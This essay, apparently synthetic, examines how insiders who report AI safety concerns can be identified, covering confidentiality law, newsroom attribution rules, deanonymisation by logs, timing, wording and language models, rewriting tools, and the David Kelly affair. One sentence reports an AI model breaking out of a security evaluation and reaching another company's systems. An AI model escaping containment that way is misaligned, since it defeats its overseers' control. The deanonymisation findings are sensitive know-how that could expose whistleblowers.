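# Protecting the identity of insiders who take AI safety concerns to the press or regulators

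## What it means to protect an insider's identity

Protecting an insider's identity means keeping an organisation from learning which of its own people passed on information about it. Much of the law on this developed around financial fraud, unsafe products and government misconduct. This protection matters in AI because the people who first notice a danger in a new system usually work for the company building it. They can take their concern to a regulator or a journalist, who may promise to keep their names secret.

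In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at an AI company tells a reporter that her employer skipped a planned test before releasing a model. The story appears in the morning and credits "a person familiar with the testing" without naming her. Six people worked on that test, and she had argued at a meeting the week before that the release should wait. By evening her colleagues know she was the source, even though the reporter has kept his promise not to name her and nobody has leaked a document with her name on it.

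The researcher is an *insider*, a current or former employee, contractor or official with non-public knowledge of an organisation. She is also a *safety dissenter*, an insider who objects to a decision because of the danger it creates, whether or not it breaks a law. (The usual term in statutes and among campaigners is "whistleblower", which often implies a report of wrongdoing.) The *recipient* is whoever receives the concern. Hers was a journalist, but it could have been an internal office, a regulator, a legislator or an outside evaluator (an independent body that examines a company's models).

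### Anonymity and confidentiality

People often confuse anonymity with confidentiality, as Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out. Anonymity means the recipient does not know who the insider is, while confidentiality means the recipient knows but must not tell others. Any newspaper would call the researcher an anonymous source, but she never had anonymity in this sense, because the reporter knew her name and his editor may have known it too. The Associated Press (2006), a news agency whose rules many journalists follow, requires a manager to learn the source's identity before the story goes out and to keep it secret, as the reporter must.

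Confidentiality depends on the people who know the insider's name and on whether the law can compel them to reveal it. Journalists can face subpoenas for their sources, according to The Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for technology staff. The US Office of Special Counsel, which takes disclosures from federal employees, explains in *Confidentiality & Anonymity When Filing a Disclosure Claim* that it will not reveal a name without consent, except in rare cases where the Special Counsel finds an imminent danger to public health or safety or an imminent crime. The more urgent an insider's safety warning is, the more likely it is to fall under this exception.

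If an insider stays anonymous, the people who receive the disclosure can't reveal her name, but the information itself may still identify her. In the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, the lawyer Dana Gold notes that more than 95 percent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem inside the organisation. By the time the story comes out, managers have usually already heard the complaint from a particular person. The figure comes from a 2011 US business survey, so it is at best a rough guide to AI laboratories, but an earlier internal complaint can expose a source whatever the exact number. Gold adds that even an employee who never complained may be identified, because a specific disclosure points to somebody's job and expertise.

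Anonymity also has disadvantages for the insider. A recipient who does not know who she is usually cannot ask her follow-up questions. And in the United States, Gold writes, an employee who claims *retaliation*, meaning harm done to an insider because of a disclosure, must show that the employer knew about her disclosure. An employer may correctly guess an anonymous insider's identity, punish her, and then deny having known anything. Gold concludes that going public is sometimes safer, since it puts the employer on notice and brings allies, though it also guarantees that the employee "will burn professional bridges".

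### The terms on which people talk to reporters

An insider who speaks to a reporter also has to agree with the reporter on how the information may be used and attributed. Four phrases cover most arrangements, but their meanings vary. The table compares the Associated Press definitions, as reproduced in the Online News Association's *Interviewing*, with the ground rules the US State Department had in 2012 for reporters interviewing its officials.

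| Term | Associated Press | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter may use everything and names the speaker | The reporter may quote the official by name and title |
| On background | The reporter may publish on negotiated terms, usually with a general description of the speaker's position | The reporter may quote or paraphrase and credits a "State Department official" or "Administration official", as the official chooses |
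| Deep background | The reporter may use the information but attributes it to nobody | The reporter may not quote the official or mention a source at all |
| Off the record | The reporter may not publish the information | The reporter may not use the information in the story |

The State Department's entry for deep background contradicts itself. It suggests wording such as "it has been learned that" for the published story, but then bars the reporter from using any of the information in the story. "Off the record" is also understood in different ways. Some people who ask for it mean "on background", according to Oxford University Press' *Levels of Attribution*, and reporters sometimes treat what they hear off the record as a lead to other sources. The Associated Press (AP) allows its own staff to pursue such information elsewhere. An insider who thinks her conversation with a reporter is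 private may therefore see what she said published and credited to someone else, and her employer may wonder who first disclosed it. It is sensible to settle the terms explicitly before the interview, as the AP recommends.

Speaking to a reporter on background carries a particular risk for insiders, because the description that replaces their name can identify them. In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press asks its reporters to describe a source as specifically as possible, so that readers can judge the source's credibility. The Society of Professional Journalists wants the description to be clear without pointing to the person. These aims are easy to reconcile for "a senior official" in a large ministry, but may be hard to reconcile when the source is one of six people who worked on a test.

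In some newsrooms, people other than dissenters are the main users of these arrangements. The Associated Press found that background briefings with government officials had become routine by 2006, and the Star Tribune has complained that such officials speak "with the full knowledge and approval of their bosses". Companies also give statements on background. *The Scourge of "On Background" in Silicon Valley* (2020), from the technology news outlet The Markup, describes an email that Amazon sent to reporters after the investigative newsroom Reveal published figures on injuries in Amazon's warehouses. One section, labelled "on background", attacked Reveal as an advocacy organisation that did not practise objective journalism. The Markup refuses such terms from paid spokespeople and reserves anonymity for people who could suffer for what they disclose. Press Gazette reported that The Verge and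 Wired later adopted policies against companies' background statements.

The Amazon email shows a powerful organisation discrediting a critic without putting its name to the attack, although the email concerned a newsroom and Amazon was not looking for a source. An employer or a ministry can speak about an insider on the same terms, and a rule meant to protect the weaker party then protects the employer or ministry instead.

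### Two kinds of rule

Schiffner and Berendt, in seminar slides on whistleblowing (2022), list three ways to reduce the risk of retaliation: make retaliation illegal, make it unattractive, or make it impossible by letting people report anonymously. Laws mostly take the first approach, but they can also come close to the third by forbidding people who know the insider's name to disclose it. A *retaliation rule* punishes harm after it has happened, whereas an *identity rule* is meant to keep the name from becoming known.

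The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which obliges member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, covers both retaliation and confidentiality. Article 19 bans many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, ostracism, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. Under Article 5, harm counts as retaliation only if the report "prompted" it. Article 16 lets only authorised staff learn the reporting person's identity, or any information from which somebody could deduce it "directly or indirectly", unless that person explicitly consents. Disclosure itself breaches Article 16, so the insider does not have to show that anyone harmed her afterwards. Article 23 requires separate penalties for retaliation and for breaches of confidentiality.

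The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. Recital 82 calls confidentiality an "essential ex-ante measure to prevent retaliation". Recital 93 explains why a ban on retaliation would be weak on its own: employers tend to give other reasons for their actions, and they have more power and resources to document those reasons. Two cases at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difficulty. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied any link to her objections; she denies the discrimination. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the company dismissed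 the three researchers in October for what it called a "breach of trust". An outsider cannot tell who is right in either case.

Under European law, once an insider shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, Article 21(5) requires the court to presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. This helps her much more than American law, which requires her to prove what the employer knew. The presumption does not restore her job while the case runs, although Article 21(6) provides for interim relief. Recital 96 states that dismissal can ruin a person financially before a court decides.

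Identity rules also have gaps. Once colleagues know an insider's name, a court cannot undo that. Article 16(2) also permits disclosure where the law requires it for an investigation or a trial, for instance to let an accused person mount a defence, though the insider is normally warned first. More fundamentally, the rule covers how organisations and authorities handle reports. In the invented case, the researcher went to a reporter and her colleagues guessed it was her. None of those colleagues held her report, so Article 16 does not protect her. She would have to rely on the ban on retaliation, which covers a public disclosure only if it meets the conditions in Article 15, such as reasonable grounds to see an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

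Secrecy rules and bans on retaliation fit together in one respect, because the bans can still protect an insider whose identity gets out. A submission to a committee of the Parliament of Australia observed that protections for an anonymous discloser take effect only if somebody later reveals who it was. Under Article 6(3) of the Directive, people who reported anonymously likewise keep their protection against retaliation if an employer identifies them afterwards.

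### Dangers that break no law

The argument so far holds only if the law covers the insider's disclosure, which is often the weakest point for a safety dissenter. Her employer skipped a test that it had planned for itself, and perhaps no statute required it. The Directive protects reports of "breaches", which Article 5 limits to unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules in listed fields such as product safety and public health. The limit affects both kinds of rule, because the "reporting person" whose identity Article 16 protects is defined as someone who reports a breach. A reasonable mistake does not remove protection, since Article 6 requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within scope. But an insider who knows that the danger is lawful cannot rely on that provision.

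American law has a similar gap. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a federal statute, note that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees make them. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only violations of law, though New York's is an exception. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a security evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

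In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), LawAI argued strongly against protecting only insiders who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. A law with that limit would protect the researcher because the test was in her employer's plan, but she would lose her protection if her employer had never planned the test. A company could also reduce the number of protected disclosures by promising less. Existing laws that protect warnings about lawful dangers instead base protection on how serious and how likely the harm is.

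That is the better test, but it is harder for the insider to meet. Someone who reports a forged invoice can point to the invoice, while a safety dissenter has to defend a forecast, often against colleagues who have seen the same results and disagree in good faith. She is probably also easier to identify, because someone with a minority view about a risk has usually argued for it in meetings.

### What the known cases can prove

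Evidence about exposure comes mostly from a skewed sample, the cases that became public. Suppose that a hundred insiders talk to reporters in a year and employers identify ten of them. Those ten may lose their jobs, sue or testify, and their stories reach newspapers and law reports. The other ninety leave no story of exposure. Someone collecting cases would find only the ten, and the collection would look much the same if a thousand people had talked and ten had been identified. It can show how exposure happens but not how likely it is. Some named insiders were never exposed, because they chose to be known, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

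AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* gives some idea of how many cases a list of named insiders would miss. AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies, selected 30 cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as AI safety concerns. The anonymous cases from that year outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented in nearly a decade. The comparison is loose, because AIWI chose the cases and the sixteen it describes include a story about stalled data-centre deals and another whose main critics gave their names. A count of cases also doesn't show how many people were involved, which ranged from one source to more than thirty.

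An employer may still find out who a source is even if she is never named in print. If it then quietly passes her over for promotion, it leaves no more public trace than a company that never learned her name, so some of AIWI's thirty may look like successes even though the protection failed.

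## How a person can be identified without being named

In the invented case, colleagues combined a newspaper story with their memory of a meeting and concluded that the safety researcher was the source. This is *indirect identification*, which means working out who an insider is from details, documents, behaviour or official hints, without being given the name. The searcher may be an employer, an investigator or a curious colleague, and usually starts with everyone who might have talked, then rules people out. Those who could still be the source, given everything the searcher knows, form the *candidate pool*, which computer scientists call the anonymity set. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) uses this idea to treat anonymity as a matter of degree that increases with the number of people in the set.

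### Counting the candidates

Suppose a newspaper reports that managers at a company with 2,000 employees overrode a safety warning. The article quotes an internal document, describes the meeting where the managers did this, and sets out the case against the decision in detail.

| What the searcher concludes | People who still fit | Suspicion of each, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| The source works for the company | 2,000 | 0.05% |
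| The source could read the document | 60 | 1.7% |
| The source attended the meeting | 12 | 8.3% |
| The source objected at the meeting | 4 | 25% |

Each detail looks harmless, and a reporter might include all three to show that the source was well placed. Together they remove 1,996 people.

How far a reader can narrow down the source of an article depends on what that reader already knows. A member of the public may know only that the source is one of a company's 2,000 employees, while whoever took the minutes of a meeting described in the article can narrow the source to four people. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) measures this effect in data on students of the online-course provider EdX. A prospective employer could use the facts on a résumé to single out 5,546 students, about a third of those who had earned a certificate. A casual acquaintance could single out 6.7 percent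 of all the students in the data. An editor who knows only what the public knows may therefore mistakenly believe that a story protects its source.

The pool of suspects is also smaller for anyone in it, because an innocent objector can rule herself out and has only three others to suspect. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (2025), a study in formal logic, points out that if only two people know a fact and one reveals it, the other knows immediately who spoke. It defines an anonymous statement as safe only if at least three people know the fact, at least three know that three know it, and so on.

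Elimination can go wrong because it assumes that the source meets every condition. One of the twelve may have described the meeting to a friend who was not there, and the friend may have called the reporter. In that case, none of the four people at the bottom of the table is the source, and the searcher cannot tell this from the numbers.

### When suspicion is unequal

The table treats the four objectors alike, which a real employer is unlikely to do. If one of them has a reputation for speaking out, the searcher might think her five times as likely to be the source as each of the others. The weights would then be 5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so suspicion of her would be 5/8, or 62.5 percent, and suspicion of each of the others would be 1/8. In a pool of *n* people where one person has weight *w* and everyone else has weight 1, suspicion of that person is *w* / (*w* + *n* − 1).

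This figure describes the searcher's belief, and it is the same whether or not she has spoken to a reporter. The weight of five may be a poor guess, because an employee who knows that everyone would suspect her has a good reason to keep quiet.

Her reputation for dissent raised the searcher's estimate that she was the source from 1/4 to 5/8. The pool would have to contain 45 other people, instead of three, to bring that estimate down to 1/10. Dissent inside the company therefore raises an insider's risk of exposure before she discloses anything.

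Colleagues are at risk too. By the same arithmetic, an employer that punishes its leading suspect will punish the wrong person in three cases out of eight, even if the weight of five is correct. Staufer and colleagues warn that a company could instead dismiss a whole department of five people in retaliation, so having several suspects does not guarantee anyone's safety. An employer's confidence is also a poor guide to who the insider is. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), a study of computer science conferences at which reviewers do not see authors' names, reports that committee members repeatedly admitted that they had been sure who wrote a paper and were wrong.

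An American case suggests how investigators can use an old complaint as a list of suspects. After the New York Times revealed a secret wiretapping programme in 2005, investigators questioned Diane Roark, a former senior staff member of the House Intelligence Committee. According to her lawsuit, which Courthouse News reported, she swore in an affidavit that she was not the source, and the FBI raided her property several months later. Agents searched the homes of two associates, William Binney and J.K. Wiebe, at the same time. Kenny (2014), in the partisan magazine The New American, quotes Binney as saying that the FBI raided everyone who had signed an earlier complaint of fraud and waste at the National Security Agency (NSA), and that the leak was a pretext. Both accounts come from people with a grievance, and they do not establish why the FBI chose those homes. But investigators who started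 with known critics would produce the pattern Binney describes, even if they had no wish for revenge.

### Logs, marks and timing

Insiders can be identified by file records and marks on documents, as well as by what they write. *Access logs* record who opened, copied or printed a file. *Document marks* are traces on the copy, such as folds, hidden codes or small differences between versions. Both helped investigators identify Reality Winner, a contractor who in 2017 mailed a classified report on Russian interference in the American election to the news outlet The Intercept.

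The outlet gave a copy of the report to the agency that had written it and asked about it. In the *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017), the FBI agent Justin Garrick describes what followed. The agency noticed that the pages appeared creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of a secure area. An audit found that six people had printed the report. Only one of them, Winner, had exchanged emails with the outlet from her desk computer. The outlet had contacted the agency on 30 May, and by 3 June Garrick was at Winner's home, where she admitted sending the report.

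Public discussion at the time focused on the nearly invisible yellow dots on the published copy. Most newer printers leave a pattern of such dots on each page, as the security writer Graham Cluley explains in *How The Intercept might have helped unmask Reality Winner to the NSA*. Fortune (2017) judged the traces on Winner's work computers to be a far bigger giveaway. That fits Garrick's account, in which the print log reduced the pool to six people and investigators used the emails to identify one of them. The emails were weaker evidence than the outcome suggests, because Garrick does not describe their contents, and an innocent colleague who had printed the report and once written to the outlet would have looked the same in the audit.

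*Timing* can link a person to a disclosure, as when someone opens a document and a reporter calls the next morning. *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums* (2022) shows how strong such evidence can be. People tend to do similar tasks in one sitting, so a reviewer of scientific papers may post comments on several papers within minutes. Suppose an author thinks ten reviewers are equally likely to have written an anonymous comment on her paper. She then sees that one of them commented on a different paper within five minutes of that comment. The study estimates the chance of such a close match at 30.1 percent if the same person wrote both comments and 0.66 percent if different people did. The probability that this reviewer wrote the comment on her paper rises from 10 percent to 0.301 / (0.301 + 9 × 0.0066), or 83.5 percent.

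When a recipient acts on a report, the timing can help identify who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an auditor who keeps an employee's report secret but investigates her organisation soon afterwards. The organisation never sees the report, but if only a few employees had the relevant information, it can guess from the audit who supplied it. The paper applies this to AI developers, which might draw similar conclusions from the date or subject of a model evaluation. Richter and Kusner propose adding some randomness to the choice of targets, so that an audit no longer proves that anyone complained.

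### Wording

The content of a disclosure can narrow the pool of possible sources even if it includes no names. Staufer and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report that the head of a paint company's laboratory group poured a toxin into a sink "after our group meeting". The word "our" places the writer among the five employees in the group. If only one of them stayed behind when the meeting ended, the word "after" identifies her. Deleting the group head's name would not have concealed his identity, since his job title and the date also identify him.

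Software that removes names and similar identifiers leaves most other clues to a person's identity in place. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical texts. Some facts, such as the result of a test that only six people ran, point to the insider however she words them.

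### Writing style and language models

*Writing style* includes punctuation, sentence length, favourite words and spelling mistakes. Researchers have used it for decades to identify who wrote a text. Language models can now combine it with clues from the content, and they have greatly reduced the work of finding an author.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model with web access could name the people behind online accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so the model's answers could be checked. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise each user's posts, and gave the summary to a model-driven search agent. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each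 attempt cost between one and four dollars. Most of the evidence came from what people said about their work and interests, and writing style mattered less.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample makes the method look more effective than it is, because people who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide. They also tried a harder set of interviews, which Anthropic had redacted before publication to protect the scientists who took part. Of 33 scientists who discussed past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not fully verify them.

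In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with the system set so that nine out of ten of its answers were right. It found 68.3 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000, so a large pool gave less protection than one might expect. The amount a person wrote made more difference. When they matched film discussions by the same Reddit users in different forums, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

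An experiment on scientific reviews comes closer to the position of a safety dissenter, who often writes technical criticism of other people's work. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) removed the signatures from 298 signed reviews and used their system to find the paper that each reviewer had written among a median of 414 papers from the same broad field. The system ranked the right paper first for 34.6 percent of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4 percent, compared with 0.5 and 5.3 percent for random guessing. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the final stage, it ranked the right paper first for 56.4 percent of reviews, at a cost of $143 for the whole set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined 9.2 percent of the comparisons on safety grounds, but the system still ranked the right paper first for 44.3 percent of reviews.

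Neither experiment used a workplace disclosure, and accuracy might be higher or lower there. Members of one safety team share a vocabulary, which makes them harder to tell apart than scientists from different specialities. However, an employer may need to compare only 12 or 60 people, and it holds years of their emails and reports. Without such samples, models can do badly. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), three open models received only labels for the candidate authors, and one of them was right 6 percent of the time with ten candidates, which is worse than guessing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that collects articles by each candidate, measures their style and uses a language model to weigh the comparison. An employer could run a similar comparison on its own files. OpenAI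 has an internal tool for tracing leaks.

An insider who only talks to a reporter leaves fewer traces of her style, since the reporter writes the story. Her style is more likely to identify her when she submits a written report or when an article quotes her at length.

### Rewriting a report to hide its author

Language models can disguise a writer as well as recognise one. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether measures of style could match personal narratives rewritten by language models to their originals. The measures failed for more than 85 percent of the texts, whichever model did the rewriting. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) found that the features that make a paraphrase sound like its author also make the author recognisable, so the degree of rewriting matters.

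Removing a writer's style from a text does little to hide the clues in its content. When Wang and Luo had a model rewrite the reviews in neutral academic English, the information their system could draw from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The system still placed the right paper in the top ten for 49.7 percent of reviews. This result may overstate the protection that rewriting gives, because they did not adapt the system to rewritten text, as a determined searcher would.

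Staufer and colleagues built a tool for whistleblowers that deals with both problems. It first rates words by risk, with names and dates highest, unusual or misspelled words next, and ordinary nouns lowest. The insider can change these ratings, since she knows which details point to her. The tool then deletes risky words or replaces them with more general ones, such as "vehicle" for "car", and a language model paraphrases the remaining text into neutral prose.

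Researchers tested a tool that rewrites text to hide who wrote it, using film reviews by 62 authors. Standard attribution software identified the author of an original review 98.81 percent of the time. The tool's most protective setting cut this to 31.22 percent, which is still about twenty times better than random guessing. The researchers also measured how much meaning the rewritten reviews kept, using a similarity score on which unchanged text gets 1. The best score, 0.731, came from a milder setting with a smaller model, so no single version of the tool achieved both the 31.22 percent rate and the 0.731 score.

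The tool's errors were more worrying than the loss of detail. In a second test, on 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it added about five new names, dates or other specific items per case on average. New article numbers appeared in 43.3 percent of the rewritten texts, new dates in 20.5 percent, and names of people absent from the original in 4.7 percent. An insider who submitted a text with errors like these could accuse a stranger or give her employer an easy way to discredit her. The tool also missed nearly half of the direct identifiers, partly because the model put names back with slightly different spellings.

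A third test used congressional testimony by an investigator in the Hunter Biden tax case. The tool changed "gray hairs" to "grey body covering". It also replaced "DOJ Tax", the witness's term for the Justice Department's tax division, with the words "proper noun". Readers could no longer tell which body had approved charges and then reversed itself, which was the point of the complaint.

Today's models would write better prose than this tool, whose largest model had three billion parameters. But Wang and Luo's rewrites kept the meaning of the reviews almost intact, and with it the clues from content. An insider can remove those clues only by giving less detail, and a report with too little detail is useless. Staufer and colleagues show the extreme case with a version of the paint company report in which somebody poured a liquid into something on some date. That version is too vague for anyone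 to identify its author or investigate the claim. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) offers a compromise, which is to replace risky details with more general terms that are still true. This also avoids visible gaps, which can attract a searcher's attention.

### What a legal definition has to cover

A law that forbids a recipient to disclose "identifying information" has to define the phrase. The European directive's wording covers indirect clues, which in principle includes all those above. A definition that listed only names, addresses and job titles would miss most of them.

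The definition of identifying information should cover any detail that the employer could use to identify the source, since the employer holds the logs, the minutes and the writing samples. It should also cover details that identify the source only when combined with others, including those already public. For example, if 12 people fit what the public knows about the document and the meeting, a regulator who mentions that the source had objected could reduce the pool to four.

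The law should also recognise that a source can be identified when more than one person fits the description. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) criticises the American approach to anonymised data for recognising re-identification only where a record is unique. Under such a test, it would be lawful to disclose that the source was one of the four objectors, although the outspoken one would then be suspected with 62.5 percent confidence. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the smallest group of suspects whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. A fixed minimum number of candidates would not work as a legal rule, because a number large enough to protect an unremarkable employee may still leave a known critic exposed.

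Actions can identify a source as well as words can. Handing over a copy that still shows its folds and printer dots can reveal as much as a sentence about the source, and so can opening an inspection the day after a report arrives. Richter and Kusner observe that confidentiality rules typically protect the reporting channel but give no guarantee about what an organisation may infer from the auditor's later actions.

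A rule this broad could stop regulators from doing their job, because they usually have to put specific facts to the company. Requiring them to disclose only the details the investigation needs, and to consult the insider first, would limit the damage. Often, no one but the insider can tell a regulator that only two other people knew about a test result, or that she alone stayed behind after the meeting.

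## Background briefings and the confirmation of guessed names: the David Kelly case

In July 2003 the British Ministry of Defence exposed one of its advisers, the biologist and former United Nations weapons inspector David Kelly, without announcing his name. It published a description of him, answered reporters' questions about his career, and told its press officers to confirm his name to any reporter who guessed it. After Kelly died, the government asked a judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate. *Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly* (Hutton, 2004) reprints the letters, interview notes and press office drafts behind the ministry's decisions.

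### How the ministry came to describe him

Kelly met the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan at a London hotel on 22 May 2003. The government's dossier on Iraq had claimed that the country could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. A week after the meeting, Gilligan reported that the government had probably known this claim was wrong and that Downing Street had ordered the dossier to be "sexed up". The government denied both charges, and Gilligan answered questions about his unnamed source before the Foreign Affairs Committee of the House of Commons.

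A friend of Kelly's read that evidence and thought some of the comments sounded like him. Kelly then wrote to his line manager, Bryan Wells, on 30 June to admit the meeting. He did not believe he was the main source, because he remembered making no allegations about the dossier. The ministry's personnel director, Richard Hatfield, interviewed him on 4 July and found that he had broken the rules on contact with journalists, but decided against formal disciplinary action.

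At first the ministry's most senior official, Sir Kevin Tebbit, advised against using Kelly's account in public because nobody could be sure he was the source. The next day The Times printed details it had got from the BBC. Gilligan's source was supposedly one of about 100 British specialists working in Iraq, and the BBC had been unable to reach him with further questions. Kelly was in England at the time, so the details did not fit him perfectly, but Tebbit thought they pointed more strongly to him. A member of staff who had known nothing about the matter remarked that the paper had "all but named him". People at the BBC had helped to narrow the list of possible sources while the BBC was refusing to name its source.

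Hatfield interviewed Kelly again on 7 July and showed him a draft press statement. It described someone working in the ministry who had met Gilligan on 22 May and did not belong to the intelligence services. According to his note of the meeting, Hatfield told Kelly that he did not think it would be necessary to reveal the name, "at least initially", but that it was quite likely to come out. Kelly accepted the draft.

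The following afternoon, officials in Downing Street wrote a longer statement. It added that the official was an expert on weapons of mass destruction, had advised ministers, had known Gilligan for some months and had contributed to the dossier's history of UN inspections. Hatfield read it to Kelly over the telephone at 5.10pm, and Kelly said he was content. The ministry issued it about 35 minutes later.

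### The instruction to confirm the name

Press offices usually prepare a list of likely questions and approved answers to go with a statement. The ministry's Director of News, Pamela Teare, revised the list for this statement several times with colleagues, and the answer about Kelly's name changed completely. Hutton quotes three versions.

| Draft | Answer about the name | Warning to Kelly |
|---|---|---|
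| 4 July | Press officers refuse to name him, because "there is nothing to gain" | Not needed |
| Intermediate | Press officers confirm the name if several callers put it to them | Somebody tells him before they confirm it |
| 8 July, final | Press officers confirm the name to anyone who offers it, and add his job title | None |

Teare told the inquiry that her thinking had developed, partly because she learned on 8 July that Kelly already knew his name was likely to become public. That does not explain why she dropped the warning. Kelly had heard that reporters might work out who he was, but nobody told him that his employer would confirm a correct guess. Teare accepted that there was no reason he could not have known. Tebbit read and approved the final version.

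The approved answers also revealed much more than the statement Kelly had heard. Reporters who asked could learn that the official had held his post for three or four years, had previously worked for UNSCOM (the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons), was mid-ranking and had recently spent a week in Iraq. A reporter could then ignore most of the ministry and look for a former UN inspector. On the evening of 8 July, Teare told some callers that she would not give the name but would confirm it if they already had it, which gave them a reason to call back with guesses.

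On 8 July Geoff Hoon, the Defence Secretary, offered to give the BBC's chairman, Gavyn Davies, the official's name in confidence if Davies would immediately confirm or deny that this was Gilligan's source. Davies refused, writing that he did not know who the source was and that the offer looked like an attempt to make the BBC reveal him. Hoon sent him a letter with Kelly's name the next day anyway. According to Morris in the New Zealand Herald, an email that reached the inquiry late showed that Hoon was acting on a suggestion from the prime minister's chief of staff. Hoon's office made sure that Davies had a fax machine to himself for the letter, but on the same day the ministry's press officers were ready to confirm the name to any newspaper.

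Tom Kelly, one of the prime minister's official spokesmen, also gave political reporters two background briefings on 9 July. He testified that he was trying to keep David Kelly's name confidential while explaining why the ministry's description of him differed from the BBC's. The BBC had announced the evening before that Gilligan's source did not work in the Ministry of Defence. After David Kelly's death, it confirmed that he was the source. His formal employer was a government laboratory, but he had been on secondment to the ministry since 1996, so the denial was misleading at best. It also didn't help him, because it gave the government's spokesman a reason to say more about him.

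The Financial Times put Kelly's name to Teare at about 5.30pm on 9 July, and she confirmed it. The Guardian, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph got the same confirmation soon afterwards. The Times offered twenty other names before Kelly's.

Nobody told Kelly for another hour and a half. The chief press officer heard of the confirmations at about 6pm and called Tebbit's office, which spent half an hour trying to find Wells. Wells was on a train and had not been warned that he might be needed. He reached Kelly at 7.03pm on a bad line, and the call lasted 46 seconds. A Sunday Times reporter who had suspected Kelly independently was at his house by 7.30pm and told him that more journalists were coming. Kelly and his wife packed and left within ten minutes.

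### Gilligan's message to Parliament

The Foreign Affairs Committee now wanted to question Kelly in public. Tebbit recommended refusing, partly to show "some regard for the man himself", and letting him appear only before the Intelligence and Security Committee, which met in private. Hoon agreed to both hearings.

On 14 July, the day before the public hearing, Gilligan emailed a Liberal Democrat official, who forwarded the message to David Chidgey, a member of the committee. Gilligan suggested questions for Kelly and supplied a long quotation criticising the dossier. He wrote that Kelly had said this to Susan Watts, the science editor of the BBC programme Newsnight, who had broadcast similar allegations without naming her source. The BBC had said publicly that Watts and her editor were unwilling to reveal the source, and that she and Gilligan had never met, spoken or corresponded. Gilligan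 may therefore have worked out for himself that Kelly was her source, but he presented it as fact. In the same message he declined to say whether Kelly was his own source and accused the ministry of "playing games to try to eliminate names".

Chidgey read the quotation aloud at the hearing and asked whether Kelly still agreed with it. Kelly replied that he did not recognise the comments and that he had met Watts only once, the previous November. He later added that they had spoken by telephone four or five times. Hutton established that they had talked on 7 May and 30 May. Kelly had spoken to Watts in confidence, but one of Watts's colleagues had put him in a position where he had to either admit a second unauthorised disclosure or deny it to Parliament on live television.

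Kelly appeared before the private committee on 16 July. He was dead by 18 July, and Hutton concluded that he had taken his own life. His daughter testified that the prospect of the televised hearing had distressed him deeply. He was under several kinds of pressure that month, and the evidence does not show that the naming alone caused his death.

### Why confirming guesses gives the name away

Suppose a reporter has a list of 20 people who fit the ministry's description and thinks them equally likely. She reads out one name at a time to a press officer who answers truthfully. On average she needs (1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5 guesses. If she starts with a favourite who has an even chance of being the right person, and the other 19 are equally likely, the average falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6.

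Journalists can identify someone faster by asking about the person than by guessing names. Each yes-or-no answer can rule out about half of the list, so five well-chosen questions are enough to find one person among 20. The ministry's brief provided answers to such questions, including whether the official was in Iraq or held a senior rank. Counsel to the inquiry suggested to Teare that the result was close to a game of twenty questions. She replied that the journalists had created any guessing game themselves.

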